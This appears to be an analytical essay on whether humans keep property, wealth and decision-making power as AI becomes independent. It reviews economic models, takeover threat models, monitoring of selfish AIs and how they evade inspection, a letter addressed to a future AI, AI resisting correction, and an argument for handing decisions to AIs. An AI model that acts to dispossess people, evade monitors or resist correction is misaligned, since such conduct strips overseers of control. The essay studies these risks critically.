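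Assadi's argument assumes that there are many AIs and that none can rule alone, since a single AI that quickly surpassed everyone would have no equals to fear. He puts the chance of a runaway burst of software improvement at 5 to 10 per cent, because AI progress has so far depended on growing supplies of chips and data, and a sudden burst would have to happen without that growth. If no burst happens, he expects AIs to join the economy gradually and come to depend on its laws.

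He adds that paying AIs wages would give companies a reason to build better ones. Companies could recover the cost of training an AI only if it chose to hand over some of its earnings, so they would try to build AIs that wanted to share. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take the AIs' goals as given.

### Whether AIs could draw the line at humans

AIs could rob humans without endangering one another if they all adopted the rule that only AIs may own property. An AI would know that it wasn't human, so it would not need to fear being robbed next.

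Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world into two groups never lead to war, let alone extermination. AIs built by rival companies might have more in common with their human partners than with one another. He thinks people could make the line between humans and AIs more obvious by keeping AIs in servitude, since slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. In 1804, for example, Haiti's new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of all the French there. Giving AIs rights would remove the grievance they share.

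He also doubts that AIs would coordinate perfectly. They might hide their strength from one another or be unable to guarantee their promises. Even if they jointly built another AI to enforce an agreement, one of them could secretly give it a flaw.

These are good reasons to doubt that AIs would act as one, but they wouldn't need to in order to follow a rule that each could see was safe. Texans can imagine being treated like Alaskans because the two groups are so similar, whereas the difference between an AI and a human would be obvious.

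Assadi's case is stronger if we ask why AIs would take from humans in particular. If the reason was that humans had become obsolete, it would also apply to every AI that a newer model overtook. An AI that expected to be overtaken might prefer a law that lets the obsolete keep what they own. How well this protected humans would depend on whether most AIs expected to become obsolete and cared what happened to them then, or were content for newer models to replace them.

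### Peoples and animals that property law failed to protect

Many times in history, a stronger group has taken nearly everything from a weaker one while the property of the stronger group's own members stayed safe. Assadi discusses the Cherokees, who had treaties with the US government. Thomas Jefferson had hoped that Native Americans would take up modern farming and need less land, and Assadi says that this worked well for the Cherokees. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma.

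Assadi argues that this was a mistake because other tribes stopped trusting the government's offers and the wars against them became more expensive. But those costs came from tribes that could still fight. White settlers kept buying farms, though his argument would suggest that they should have stopped for fear that the government would remove them next. The Cherokees lost their land even though they had treaties and a productive place in the economy.

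He concedes that in nineteenth-century Tasmania it may have been rational for colonists to take everything. They slaughtered the native people in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. In his account, the two groups shared no legal system, and there was no authority the colonists could have negotiated with. By contrast, he notes, some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. He infers from such cases that robbery is most likely when a separate and much more powerful society arrives suddenly.

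If AIs instead developed inside companies and institutions that included people, Assadi thinks humans would be more like a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far better organised than he is, but it doesn't take his cart. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since both are subject to a state stronger than Amazon. If AIs ran the state too, the ice cream seller would have nobody else to appeal to.

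People have also never extended property law to animals. Assadi cites the researcher Katja Grace, who argues that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't talk to them. Ants could clean our pipes if we could explain the job and agree on a price. AIs can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't arise. But communication may not be enough, since horses learned to follow instructions and did valuable work for centuries without gaining property rights.

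Unlike horses, humans can sign contracts, go to court and own property, and they start out owning almost everything. To take that property, AIs would have to abolish rights that their own trade might already depend on. This gives humans a better chance than horses had, provided that humans and AIs use the same courts and records. If AIs built a separate system for their own dealings, they could let the human one fail without losing much.

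### Reasons addressed to a future AI

Some writers have tried to persuade AI directly to keep humans. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) addresses a future AI powerful enough to replace humanity, and Chakrabarti hopes the text will end up in its training data. It updates a letter that James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published in 2023. Chakrabarti mostly assumes that the AI will neither love nor hate people, and looks for reasons to keep them that would appeal to its own interests.

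An AI might keep humans around to preserve its options. It will know more later than it does now, and might discover a new use for them. If humans were gone, it could perhaps recreate them, but this might take more resources than leaving them alone, and the recreated humans would be less inclined to trust it. Humans may also think in ways that complement its own, or help it understand other evolved species if it ever meets any.

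Other reasons concern the AI's reputation. Unless it is sure that it will always dominate, it may one day need others to respect its property, and respecting human property now would show that it is a trustworthy partner. It might meet aliens who would judge it by how it treated its creators. Another AI, loyal to humans, might already be in hiding. The AI may also create agents and send them so far away that the speed of light prevents it from fully controlling them. Sparing its creators may help establish a norm that protects it from its creations.

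Chakrabarti also warns that the AI might be wrong about its situation. Its designers may have hidden a safeguard in it, or it may be in a simulation they built to test whether it would harm people. He argues that the AI would give up very little by sparing humanity compared with all these risks, since life on Earth uses only a small part of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

Several of these reasons could equally be reasons not to keep humans. Aliens might prefer a universe without humans, and whoever ran a simulation might be testing for ruthlessness. An AI with no evidence either way has no clear reason to favour the possibilities that suit us. The small amount of sunlight needed to keep humans isn't a decisive reason either, because an AI that wanted as many prime numbers as possible would not want to give up even that. The appeal to reputation is more persuasive, but it has the same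 weakness as Assadi's argument, since other AIs might not care how an AI treats humans.

Keeping options open is probably the best of Chakrabarti's reasons, because it requires only that the AI be unsure what it will want later and unable to easily undo extinction. But it is a reason to keep some humans, not necessarily all of them. An AI could preserve the option by keeping a few thousand people on an island, even if none of them worked for it or owned anything elsewhere.

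## Whether human usefulness lasts as AI stops depending on people

An AI that keeps people only for their usefulness will keep them only while it would lose something by no longer dealing with them. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade stops protecting people once AI no longer needs them, but people might become worse off long before that. Mohseni works out when this would happen, using a model in which the human and AI populations divide the world's resources.

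Mohseni assumes only that AI systems act as if they had goals, which may differ from people's, and that AI systems and people affect each other by what they do. The two sides don't have to negotiate. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other side is whoever controls it.

### Dividing the world's resources

The human share is the fraction of all resources that people get, and AI gets the rest. AI's independence is the share of its output it could maintain without human labour, institutions or infrastructure. If AI would produce 60 per cent as much after people stopped cooperating, its independence is 0.6. Its capability is how much it achieves towards its own goal per unit of resources. Its alignment is the weight it gives to human welfare rather than to that goal. An AI with an alignment of 0 gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply.

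People have two sources of leverage. They can withhold things that AI depends on, such as labour or chips, and they can make AI worse off if cooperation ends.

In symbols, let *x* be the human share, θ independence, κ capability and α alignment. Let *m* be the share that people need to stay productive. AI works at full productivity only if people get at least that much:

AI's output = κ(1 − *x*) if *x* is at least *m*, and θκ(1 − *x*) if it is less.

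For human welfare, Mohseni uses the formula 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything and *s* is 1, so their welfare is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI's inventions then raise *s*, so people can reach 0.63 with fewer resources. The share that restores their earlier welfare, *r*, is 1/*s*. AI tries to maximise

(1 − α) × AI's output + α × human welfare.

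People's first source of leverage is 1 − θ, the fraction of its output that AI would lose without them. The second is γ, the damage they could do to AI, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources.

### When an uncaring AI leaves people better off

Suppose AI doesn't care about people at all, so α is 0. If it takes everything, it produces κθ. If it gives people a large enough share to keep them productive, it produces κ(1 − *x*). It therefore gains from cooperating only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. People are better off than before AI only if *x* is more than *r*, and they stay productive only if *x* is at least *m*. Some share meets all these conditions only if 1 − θ is larger than both *m* and *r*, which means that

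θ < 1 − (the larger of *m* and *r*).

For example, if *s* is 10, people need a share of 0.1 to restore their earlier welfare. If 0.05 is enough to keep them productive, exchange can leave them better off only while independence is below 0.9. An AI with a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.6 would produce 60 alone, or 80 if it gave people a share of 0.2. With an independence of 0.95, it would produce 95 alone but only 90 if it gave people 0.1, so it would rather do without them.

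People could become worse off while they were still useful. At an independence of 0.93, AI would produce 93 alone and 95 if it gave people a share of 0.05. AI would gain by keeping them at work, but their welfare would be 0.39, well below the 0.63 they had before AI. Comparative advantage shows that people can add to AI's output, but they will regain their old standard of living only if what they add is worth more than the share needed to restore it.

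Capability doesn't affect the limit. If capability rose from 100 to 1,000 while independence stayed at 0.6, AI would produce 600 alone and 800 with people, so cooperation would still raise its output by a third. Greater intelligence threatens the exchange only if it also makes AI more independent or helps it negotiate better terms for itself.

Even if a mutually beneficial deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer people just enough to keep them working, or just enough to match what they would have if cooperation broke down, whichever was more. It wouldn't have to match their welfare before AI, because a breakdown wouldn't restore it. Suppose a breakdown would halve their old welfare, to about 0.32. Even if the AI couldn't produce anything without them, it could then offer the productive share of 0.05, which would give them a welfare of 0.39.

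Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62.3 per cent of them, but exchange left people better off in only 36.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges of values Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities, but the gap between them shows how much bargaining power can matter. If AI made human resources 100 times as productive, bargaining power would matter much less, because the share needed to keep people productive, still 0.05, would give them a welfare of about 0.99. AI would have to give them that share for as long as it wanted their help.

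Competition between AIs for human partners would raise the human share, though never above 1 − θ, while competition between people would lower it. If several groups can supply the same thing, each has a reason to undercut the others until it gets no more than it would without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control something AI needs, such as computing. They stay better off than before AI until independence passes 0.92, even if AI doesn't care about them. For everyone else to be better off, AI needs an alignment of 0.81 even when independence is only 0.5. This is because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the minority's advantages, the majority would also need no alignment when independence is 0.5.

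The power to do damage could protect people even from a fully independent AI. Suppose AI's capability is 100 and people could destroy 20 units of its output. AI would do better to leave them any share below 0.2 than to fight, and they need only 0.1. But if its capability rose to 1,000 and people could still destroy only 20 units, it would concede less than 0.02, which is too little for them. This leverage lasts only if the damage people can do grows with AI's output. Mohseni doesn't call such a peace mutualism, because AI would be better off if people weren't there.

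### Wages after full automation

Mohseni assumes that AI depends less on people as it becomes more capable. Economists who have modelled full automation agree that people would contribute a shrinking share of economic output, but disagree about whether workers would be poorer.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can eventually do all useful work and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality, crafts and judging may be supplementary. A fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy, so computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

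A worker's wage then can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do her work. If a computer system could do an hour of a plumber's work for $30, nobody would pay a plumber more than that for the same result. Wages stay above zero because computing power is scarce, but they stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of total computing power.

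But total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below their level before AI, because a group of workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. On these assumptions, people always add at least enough to output to restore their earlier wages, even as both amounts become tiny fractions of output. In Mohseni's terms, 1 − θ and *r* both approach zero, but 1 − θ never falls below *r*. Exchange could then protect people for much longer than we would expect from an independence of 0.9.

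The argument depends on workers being able to leave with everything they need. If they need land or energy that AI also uses, they have to compete for it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply, and that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and land would be higher than before. This would reassure workers who own land, but not those who rent and live only on their wages.

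Korinek and Suh are less optimistic about wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide jobs into small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. If human work has a maximum complexity, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse, but wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left.

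Wages could also fall before machines can do everything. When machines take over many tasks at once, workers crowd into the remaining ones, and their labour is no longer scarce. If investment later catches up, labour can become scarce again and wages can recover. But in Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation within five or 20 years, wages collapse even though output grows about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario.

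The two forecasts differ partly because they start from different economies. Restrepo compares wages after full automation with those in an economy where people do all the work without computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers already have machines that make their labour more valuable, so they have more to lose when machines can replace them. Today's workers also use machines, and those who own no machines could become poorer even if they still earned more than people working without them.

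Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", which a society reserves for people even though machines could do them. Priests and judges are possible examples. Enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising. But this works only if people still have the power to reserve jobs for one another, so it can't explain why they would keep that power.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions how quickly AI would stop needing workers. Moravec observed that things people find easy, such as walking and picking up objects, can be much harder for computers than mathematics. The paper therefore allows physical tasks to require far more computing power than mental ones. People could then keep doing essential physical work for a long time, and would do so indefinitely if computing power stopped growing or no amount of it was enough to automate that work. Labour would keep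 a positive share of income. The result holds if robots remain expensive to run, but the paper gives little reason to think they will.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Usefulness also affects how governments treat people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became more responsive partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments had a reason to build schools when they wanted an educated workforce, and to extend political rights when they needed a motivated army. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

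Kulveit and colleagues give the example of rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. Governments that need less from their people can more easily ignore them. If AI produced most of a country's taxable income and did the work of its police and army, the government could ignore its citizens more easily still. It might still hold elections while officials relied on AI to write and interpret laws that few voters could understand.

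Paying everyone an income from AI's profits would replace lost wages, but it wouldn't restore this leverage. People would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues therefore warn that using the state to fix the economy makes it even more important that the state keeps serving people.

The evidence from oil states is suggestive at best. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast some of the pressures that created them. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. Every modern state has needed people in at least some of these roles, so we have little evidence about whether democracy could survive in a state that needed them in none.

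*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If neglected schools, courts or power grids would slow AI's progress, AI still depends on the people who run them, and those people can still bargain. The criticism is weaker if AI can take over each service before it breaks down.

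### What happened to horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by about 87 per cent within four decades, from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The decline sped up over that period. The number fell by 44 per cent between 1920 and 1940, and then by about three-quarters between 1940 and 1958.

The American horse population later recovered, reaching about ten million after fifty years of growth, according to *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007). Farmers still used tractors, but people wanted horses to ride and enjoy, and owners decided how many to breed and where to keep them. A group no longer needed for its work may therefore survive because others like having it around, but those others would set the terms.

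Unlike horses, people start out with property and legal rights, so the comparison is most informative about a future in which people have already lost both.

Mohseni gives a biological example of the same process. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy to most complex cells, descend from organisms that once lived independently. They have survived inside other cells for well over a billion years, but a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Mohseni argues that weaker partners last either because the stronger one still needs them or because it controls their reproduction. Few people who hope for a partnership with AI have in mind one where AI controls human reproduction.

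### How much an independent AI would have to care

If AI no longer needs people and people can't threaten it, they will stay better off than they were before AI only if it cares about them. Mohseni calculates how much AI would have to care if it also had all the bargaining power.

Giving people slightly more resources reduces AI's output at a rate of κ and raises human welfare at some other rate. When people have exactly the share that restores their earlier welfare, the second rate is *s*/e. AI gives them more than that share only if the welfare, weighted by α, outweighs the lost output, weighted by 1 − α. Alignment must therefore exceed

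κ / (κ + *s*/e).

The result depends on whether AI also makes people's resources more productive:

| Capability (κ) | Alignment required if *s* stays at 10 | Alignment required if *s* grows as fast as capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

These numbers depend on the units chosen for AI's output and human welfare. If we made the unit of output ten times as large, the AI in the first row would have a capability of 1 and need an alignment of only 0.21, though it would behave the same. In any units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability rises without limit and *s* stays the same.

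More bargaining power for people would help only a little. With *s* at 10 and a capability of 100, no bargain could leave both sides better off unless alignment was above 0.94. What AI cared about would also matter, because developers might train it to care about something they can measure, such as how satisfied people say they are. If that measure gave only half its weight to actual welfare, an alignment of 0.97 would have the same effect as one of 0.94, and 0.94 is below the 0.96 in the table.

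A caring AI would also have to survive competition with AIs that cared less. Suppose AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and aligned ones leave 10 per cent to people. A selfish AI keeps that 10 per cent, so it spreads faster than aligned ones unless its expected penalties are at least as large. If monitors catch 30 per cent of selfish AIs and take half of what they have, the expected loss is 15 per cent and selfish AIs die out. Catching only 15 per cent lowers the expected loss to 7.5 per cent, and selfish AIs take over.

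If AIs do the monitoring and selfish ones don't report one another, the outcome also depends on how many AIs are already selfish. In the first case, selfish AIs would die out if they started as less than a third of the population and take over if they started as more. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a system as a penalty, so ordinary commercial choices could keep AI aligned as long as customers and developers could tell which systems were selfish.

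### When people repair the AIs that help them

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao test this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), using a model in which AI systems compete to reproduce. Some systems spend part of their resources on helping people, while others spend everything on copying themselves. Systems that share the same AI model and data centres can fail together, and people can then choose which to restore.

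Helping people might benefit AI systems that depend on people for repairs. Suppose two families of AI each have 100 systems. In a normal year, the selfish family doubles and the helpful one grows by only 60 per cent. The next year, a shared fault disables them all. People restore 80 per cent of the helpful systems but only 20 per cent of the selfish ones, leaving 128 helpful systems and 40 selfish ones. But if the selfish family could restore 80 per cent of its systems by itself, it would have 160 and outnumber the helpful family.

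Helping people is a form of insurance for AIs that may need human repair, so they lose this reason to help once they can repair themselves. The arrangement also fails if people can't tell which AIs helped them. People have a reason to neglect checking, since it takes effort and even those who don't check benefit from the helpful AIs that result. Growth in the AI population could also weaken the arrangement, because a limited number of human repairers would have less time for each system.

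Lo and Zhao find that AI might keep helping people, but not enough for them to survive. The danger is greatest when AI can grow without them. A shrinking human population can then restore fewer systems, which weakens AI's reason to help and speeds up the decline. If AI can't restore itself, a human decline weakens AI too, and the human population never falls to zero under Lo and Zhao's assumptions.

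Human control may not be a lasting solution either. If penalties are too weak, AI systems still gain from selfish behaviour. If penalties are very strong and inspectors make mistakes, systems may gain more by evading inspection than by changing their behaviour. Alignment that depends on control also tends to erode when the control ends. Both models treat AI as something that evolves through competition, an assumption that fits a future with millions of self-copying systems better than one where a few companies decide which systems exist.

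### If people become cheap or AI has enough

One reply to Mohseni is that AI may make the economy so large that supporting everyone costs almost nothing. This contradicts his assumption that AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value AI gets from extra resources grows without limit compared with the value people would get from them. The last column of the table shows the effect of dropping that assumption. If human productivity keeps pace with AI's capability, the alignment required stays at 0.73.

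Mohseni accepts the calculation but doubts that people's needs can keep shrinking. Better farming reduces the land needed to feed a person, but people will always need some food and somewhere to live. Needing few resources also doesn't give an uncaring AI a reason to keep them. The reply therefore makes a moderately caring AI look much safer, but not an AI that doesn't care at all.

AI may also have limited goals. An AI that wanted only to run one city's trains perfectly, for example, would gain little from controlling another continent. Mohseni repeated his calculations with goals whose value didn't grow with capability. In cases where AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people a lot of harm, the median alignment required fell from 0.984 to 0.511, and none required 0.9 or more.

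But an AI with a limited goal may still resist correction, since correction could stop it from achieving that goal. Mohseni shows that some alignment is necessary if people value control as well as consumption. Suppose they value the two equally and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. The AI would need an alignment of at least 0.17 if full control gave people a 10 per cent chance of changing its goal, and at least 0.67 if they were certain to change it. The more effective the oversight, the more the AI must care about the people overseeing it. There may also be many AIs, and one with an insatiable goal could take the resources that the others left.

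### An AI that leaves people alone

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that an AI with no need for people also has less reason to harm them. It might get its energy and materials from places nobody uses. This contradicts Mohseni's assumption that people would lose something if bargaining failed. In the worked example, people would then keep their earlier welfare of 0.63 even if AI had all the bargaining power.

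Mohseni agrees that in this case people would be no worse off than before AI, though their partnership with it would be over. But AI could still outbid them for land and energy, and if its goals are insatiable, it will eventually want what they have. Barnett's reply is therefore most convincing for an AI with limited goals, or one with so much room elsewhere that Earth's resources aren't worth taking.

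### Whether law binds without leverage

Hanson would rely on law even after people had little to offer, and Salib and Goldstein would use it to make trade with AI possible. Law can help people whose work is worth nothing if AI would lose a lot by breaking it. On this view, the losses people can impose on AI need not become small compared with what it produces.

In the worked example, a fully independent AI leaves people better off than before only if the penalty for robbing them exceeds 10 per cent of what the AI could produce. As AI became more productive, a fixed fine would eventually become trivial. A fine set at 20 per cent of output would remain large enough, but somebody would have to collect it. Legislators could pass such a law while they still had leverage, but it would have to remain in force after that leverage was gone.

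Mohseni argues that once AI no longer depends on people, a law can bind it only if another AI that cares about people enforces the law, or if a constraint is built into the AI itself. Either way, people still need an aligned AI, whether it is the one that might rob them or the one that enforces the law. If AI remains a tool, they need its owners to care about everyone else.

Assadi argues that AIs would protect everyone's property to keep their own safe. If so, the penalties for robbing a human could grow with AI's capability, because the AIs enforcing them would be growing stronger too, but only for as long as robbing a human still alarmed those AIs. Mohseni's main results don't cover this case because they treat AI as a single party.

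## Whether humans should decide when AI decides better

An AI that cared about people could keep them rich and safe while making every important decision for them. If it decided better than they could, people would need a reason to keep deciding for themselves.

### The case for handing over

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, for three reasons. Evolution gave people only a limited capacity for virtue, while designers could in principle make an AI as honest and compassionate as they liked. A superintelligent AI would also be better at hard factual questions, such as how to stop a small group from using future technology to destroy a civilisation. And it could make decisions in time when events moved too fast for people.

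Humans could hand control to AI without a coup or even a single decision, just as each generation passes control to the next without voting to do so. One of the blogger's more promising routes is to give digital minds political rights, after which they would eventually be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions.

The blogger wants AIs that study moral arguments and change their minds when an argument is good enough, rather than AIs that simply preserve today's values. Past societies kept slaves, tortured prisoners and fought unnecessary wars, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no terrible moral mistakes. Ignoring the suffering of wild animals might be one of ours, since most people have never considered whether it matters. An AI that had made the values of ancient Egypt permanent would have done great harm, and one that made ours permanent might do the same.

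The blogger compares three futures to show how much is at stake. In the first and best, AIs find the correct moral values, if there are any, and act on them. In the second, AIs act on a compromise between the views people would reach after careful reflection. If half of people would end up with one theory, 30 per cent with another and 20 per cent with a third, the AIs would decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions would. In the third, which the blogger expects if people stay in charge, nobody uses a moral theory to guide the future. The blogger guesses that the second future would be worth less than 10 per cent as much as the first, and the third less than 10 per cent as much as the second.

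These guesses rely on cases where plausible theories disagree completely. On one theory, a population is better the more total happiness it contains. On another, an extra life adds value only if its happiness exceeds some level. A galaxy full of barely happy people might be ideal on the first theory and worse than an empty galaxy on the second. People who choose the wrong theory could therefore lose almost everything, and so could an AI. This risk is as good a reason to prevent any one decision-maker from acting on its answer everywhere as it is to want the right answer.

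Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions for handing decisions over to AIs. There must be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They must be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, and stable enough to do so only for good reasons. Before they take over most decisions, they must be far more intelligent than people and have done well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company. An early handover should be reversible, perhaps through a legal process like a constitutional convention. Governments could also require AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan, which would make it harder for one company to slip its own interests into the plan.

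Skill at philosophy would be especially hard to test. The blogger suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans. Philosophers disagree about the questions the AIs are supposed to settle, so they could judge whether an AI argued carefully but would have no agreed answers to check its conclusions against.

### Advice and vetoes

People could instead stay in charge and take advice from AI. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would make Carlsen play worse. People would also tend to reject the advice they most needed. They have already corrected many of the mistakes they didn't mind correcting, so the ones left are probably those they don't want to correct. If an AI told them to take drastic action to help wild animals, most would probably ignore it.

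A human veto does have this drawback. But everyone knows that Carlsen is trying to win, and the rules of chess define winning. If the beginner suspected that someone had bribed Carlsen to lose, a veto would be useful even to a weak player. An AI with slightly wrong values would give advice that horrified people, just as a moral genius would, so people couldn't tell from their horror which one was advising them. The blogger agrees that people should settle this before handing over decisions, and thinks that they eventually can. Until they do, the argument supports preparing for a handover more than making one.

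### Whether a model of people could replace them

If people gave up the veto, they might still have something to contribute. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) give three reasons to think people will remain involved even when AI is highly capable: they have complementary abilities, they value taking part, and some goals take shape only as people take part.

Fourati and colleagues illustrate complementary abilities with an imagined AI that invents recipes from its knowledge of chemistry while people taste the results. They accept that a good enough model of human taste would make the tasters unnecessary, and they don't regard complementary abilities as a decisive reason for people to stay involved.

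The value of taking part is harder to replace. A student works through a proof to understand it, and she learns nothing if an AI that models her perfectly writes the proof she would have written. This reason for people to keep a role will last as long as they want to learn and create things, but it justifies very little human authority. The student can practise on a theorem that mathematicians proved centuries ago, and a trainee pilot can crash a simulator without hurting anyone. People could still learn and create while AI made all the decisions that affected others.

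Fourati and colleagues also mention a doctor who must approve an AI's treatment plan because she is responsible for the patient. Her involvement depends on a legal rule. Legislators could make the hospital or the AI's developer responsible instead, so they would need another reason to keep her involved.

Fourati and colleagues put most weight on what they call target emergence, in which people's goals take shape through participation. Suppose a woman asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop. After looking at several, she realises she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. Seeing the pictures has changed what she wants, rather than just helping the AI give her what she asked for.

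Sometimes such a conversation only reveals a goal that someone already had, as when a researcher knows what her paper contributes but can't yet put it into words. It may also make a vague goal more precise. In the strongest cases it replaces one standard with another, as when a designer who wanted a minimalist website decides that making it usable for disabled people matters more. A good model of people could find the researcher's unstated goal. It is less clear what such a model could do for the designer, who doesn't yet have the goal she will end up with.

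One objection is that a good enough model could predict where the conversation would lead. Fourati and colleagues reply that errors would accumulate. An AI that predicted each step with 99 per cent accuracy would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting all 100 steps right in a 100-step conversation. But the AI doesn't need to predict every step, since many different conversations might end at the same café.

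Their better reply is that if the AI showed the woman the neighbourhood café straight away, she might reject it, because she hadn't made the comparisons that would have led her to like it. The AI could persuade her with an explanation, but the explanation would then serve the same purpose as the conversation. In their view, she would still have taken part, in a compressed form.

This reply defines human participation so minimally that it is nearly impossible to eliminate. A government AI could work out which plan citizens would eventually accept, find the argument most likely to convince each of them, and collect their agreement in an afternoon. The citizens would have taken part in this sense, but most people want a larger role. Fourati and colleagues recognize this danger and distinguish influence, which they think is unavoidable, from manipulation, which undermines people's ability to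 notice, examine and resist influence. They also warn that an AI might steer many different people towards the same few goals.

Their argument applies only to goals that come from people's own judgements. People can't be left out of working out what they want, but it doesn't follow that what they want should settle what happens. An AI that pursued the moral truth, as Bentham's Bulldog hopes, could do so without people's help. To explain why the woman's own agreement counts for more than that of an accurate simulation of her, we would have to say why people should control their own lives, however well an AI could predict their choices.

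### Whether a leader must be able to suffer

Stewart thinks that certain feelings qualify people to lead, and that no model could copy them because they come from the central nervous system. He argues that people know murder is wrong partly through reasoning and partly because they can feel how terrible it must be for the victim. An AI might behave lovingly because it had calculated that this would serve its goals, but it could stop as soon as the calculation changed. Stewart compares such an AI to a psychopath, who may be especially dangerous because he is good at imitating empathy.

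The comparison is a useful warning, since kind behaviour doesn't prove kind motives. But psychopaths have nervous systems, and so did the people who ordered history's massacres, so the ability to suffer isn't enough to make someone a good leader. It may not be necessary either. Someone born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that hurting others is wrong, and can be more careful to avoid it than people who feel pain normally.

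Stewart also asserts that a nervous system has to grow biologically and that nobody could manufacture or simulate one. Even if he is right, an AI might have feelings of some other kind. His argument would then count against human leadership too, because people would know as little about how their decisions felt to AIs as AIs would know about human pain. The argument does give AIs a strong reason to listen to people about human suffering, but they could do that and still make the decisions themselves, as a doctor listens to a patient but chooses the dose.

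### How well people decide with AI's help

Experiments can test whether people improve AI's decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 10, if the better one scored 80 alone, the two together would score about 77.7.

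People with AI usually did better than people without it, though they often did no better than the AI alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Fourati and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that people and AI can do better together. That is true of some tasks, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

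The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used AI systems much weaker than today's. A stronger AI might give better advice, but it would also be better than people at more tasks, and combinations of people and AI did badly on tasks where the AI was better. Many of the experiments also gave people no training in when to trust the AI, so the average doesn't measure how well a carefully designed partnership could do.

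Later work has also found both benefits and failures. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2025 study of call centres in which customer service workers did better with AI assistance. This is good evidence that AI can help workers, but not that the workers could help an AI that answered customers by itself. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which AI predictions made some radiologists' diagnoses worse. Asking an AI to explain itself doesn't reliably help, and in some studies people who read the explanations relied on the AI more when it was wrong.

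### When a second opinion helps

Amin and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why adding a person helps only sometimes. Their simplest example is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases, and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has tested a patient and flags her, the chance that she has the disease is 6.5 per cent, because healthy people far outnumber those with the disease. If both flag her and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1 per cent.

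Now suppose the doctor and the AI reached their opinions by looking at the same X-ray in the same way. The second flag adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who treated the AI's opinion as independent would put the chance at 83.1 per cent and might start a dangerous treatment. That doctor would be counting the same evidence twice, a mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

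In the general model, a doctor and an AI each see some of the available clues about a number, such as how many days a patient will take to recover. Everyone also starts with some background knowledge. Let *p* be the precision of that knowledge, *h* the precision of the doctor's clues and *a* the precision of the AI's, and let λ be the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. The expected squared error is then

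- doctor alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1/(*p* + *a*)
- doctor who double-counts: 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*.

A doctor who combined the advice correctly would have an error of 1/(*p* + *h* + *n*), where *n* is the precision of the part of the AI's advice that is new to her. The value of *n* is (1 − λ)² ÷ (1/*a* − λ²/*h*).

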